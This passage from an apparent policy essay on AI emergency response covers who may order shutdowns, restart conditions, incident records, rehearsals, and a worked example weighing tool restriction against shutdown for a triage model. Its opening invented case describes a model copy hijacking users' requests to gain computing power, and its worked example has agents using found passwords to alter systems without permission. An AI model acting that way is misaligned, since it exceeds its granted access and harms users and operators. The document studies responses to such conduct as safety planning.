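
In the framework's most detailed invented case, about 15% of a model's answers between one and two in the morning have nothing to do with what users asked. One copy of the model has been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most users, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader orders a full shutdown, as the plan authorizes her to do. Without that authority, she would have had to wait for one of them to wake up.

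The NCSC advises organisations to name the people or groups responsible for each agent's activity. It also suggests running experiments only during office hours at first, when more people can watch, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to pause it. Giving everyone that authority suits measures that are easy to reverse, but a shutdown that affects hospitals should need approval from someone more senior. The plan also has to specify what happens if that person does not answer. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI pauses the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, according to the Gulf News article. That is a good rule for a company's own experiments, but a hospital service should switch to its fallback by default, since an unexplained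 stop could hurt patients.

Giving people authority on paper doesn't help if they are punished for using it. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) recommends an oversight group that meets often and has real authority, including the power to say no. The group should include someone who speaks for patients or customers, because the security team will hear mostly about the hazard.

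### A date for review and conditions for restoring service

*Deployment Corrections* includes a ban on redeploying a model until an independent reviewer approves it. Such a ban can last indefinitely, because the reviewer would be blamed more for approving a harmful model than for holding back a safe one. If the plan sets a review date, someone has to justify renewing the ban or let it lapse. Renewal can still become a formality, so the plan should require new evidence each time.

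An emergency plan for AI should specify who must approve a restart after a pause. O'Brien and colleagues compare AI pauses with pauses in the Covid-19 vaccine trials. Companies paused some of those trials after a participant fell ill. An independent board then investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators could accept or question. The process could be slow. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

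The plan should also set conditions for restarting the system. The developer should have found the cause, and outside testers should have checked that the repair works and has not caused new problems. Staff should also have dealt with any unfinished transactions. Commercial pressure can make a company restart too soon, especially if its contracts guarantee that the service will be available, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies. The conditions should name a test and a pass mark, because nobody can meet a requirement such as proving that no one will ever get past the safeguards.

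### A public record of both harms

O'Brien and colleagues want the developer to review the root cause of an incident afterward and ask why earlier checks missed it. A plan should also make someone responsible for recording the effects of the response. Hospitals could compare waiting times and missed diagnoses before, during and after a shutdown, and companies could count delayed work. Estimating the averted harm also requires recording the forecasts that responders made before they knew how the incident would end.

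The people who hold this information have reasons to distort it. A developer that fears lawsuits may record little harm from the stop, while an official who ordered it may exaggerate what it prevented. An independent body should therefore write the record. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports, so a fuller account should later replace the first. A forum post, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, adds that any secrecy should be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later.

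### Rehearsals

The Frontier Model Forum says that organisations with tested procedures and existing contacts respond better than those that improvise. It also warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to deal with them.

Governments have done little public rehearsal for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but this doesn't show that anyone has practised responding to them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from a workshop that the American standards agency NIST held in May 2026, covers definitions and emerging practices. No government appears to have published the results of an exercise in which officials practised withdrawing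 an AI model. Even a small exercise, such as phoning every critical customer at three in the morning, would show which parts of a plan don't work in practice.

### A worked example: hospital triage and software agents

Suppose a developer hosts a model that 200 hospitals use for emergency triage. In the hospitals, the model can only read a nurse's notes and suggest how soon a doctor should see the patient. Thousands of companies use the same model to run software agents, which can change files and send instructions to other systems.

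Three agents at different companies use passwords they have found to change systems without permission. Investigators need three days to learn whether the model is at fault or the companies set up their agents badly. The planner thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is at fault. If it is and nobody acts, she expects $1 billion of damage, spread evenly over the three days. All these numbers are invented, and a death counts as $10 million, as in the earlier examples.

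The hospitals use the model to triage 20,000 patients a day. Without it, one extra patient in 10,000 dies at hospitals that have not rehearsed a shutdown, and one in 100,000 at those that have. Half have rehearsed, so a shutdown causes 1.1 extra deaths a day. Switching to the older version of the model, which misses more of the urgent cases, causes 0.4.

The planner can choose from three measures. If she restricts tools, agents can still read and draft, but a person has to approve each change.

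| Option | Hospital deaths in three days | Loss to software customers | Response harm | Share of damage stopped | Expected damage remaining | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $0 | $0 | 0% | $200m | $200m |
| Restrict tools | 0 | $18m | $18m | 90% | $20m | $38m |
| Revert to older version | 1.2 | $15m | $27m | 70% | $60m | $87m |
| Full shutdown | 3.3 | $60m | $93m | 99% | $2m | $95m |

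Restricting tools does less than half as much total harm as a full shutdown, because triage doesn't need the tools. A full shutdown is still much better than doing nothing, so a planner who compared only those two options would order it and lose about three lives.

The estimate that the restriction would stop 90% of the damage is the least certain figure in the table, because the agents have already bypassed one set of permissions. If the restriction stopped only half the damage, its total would rise to $118 million, making it the worst of the three measures. The planner should therefore choose it only if a system outside the model enforces it.

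Reverting does badly because nobody has checked whether the older version has the same fault. If tests had shown that reverting would stop 95% of the damage, its total would be $37 million, about the same as for restricting tools.

With the list of customers, the planner can also cut off the software agents entirely and keep the hospitals connected, which avoids the deaths and lowers the total for a shutdown from $95 million to $62 million. This option is better than restricting tools if the restriction would stop less than about 78% of the damage, but it is safe only if attackers cannot use a hospital's account to run agents.

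She can use the same figures to decide what to do at each review. Restricting tools costs $6 million a day and, if the fault is real, prevents $300 million of damage a day, so the restriction is worth keeping while the probability of a fault is above 2%. If investigators find that all three companies copied the same faulty instructions and the probability falls to 1%, she should lift the restriction. If the probability rises above about 47%, she should cut off the agents but leave the hospitals connected.

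A full shutdown makes sense once the model's triage mistakes, such as marking urgent patients as able to wait, kill more than 1.1 patients a day. If all 200 hospitals had rehearsed working without the model, three days without it would cause 0.6 deaths instead of 3.3, and the threshold would be 0.2 deaths a day.
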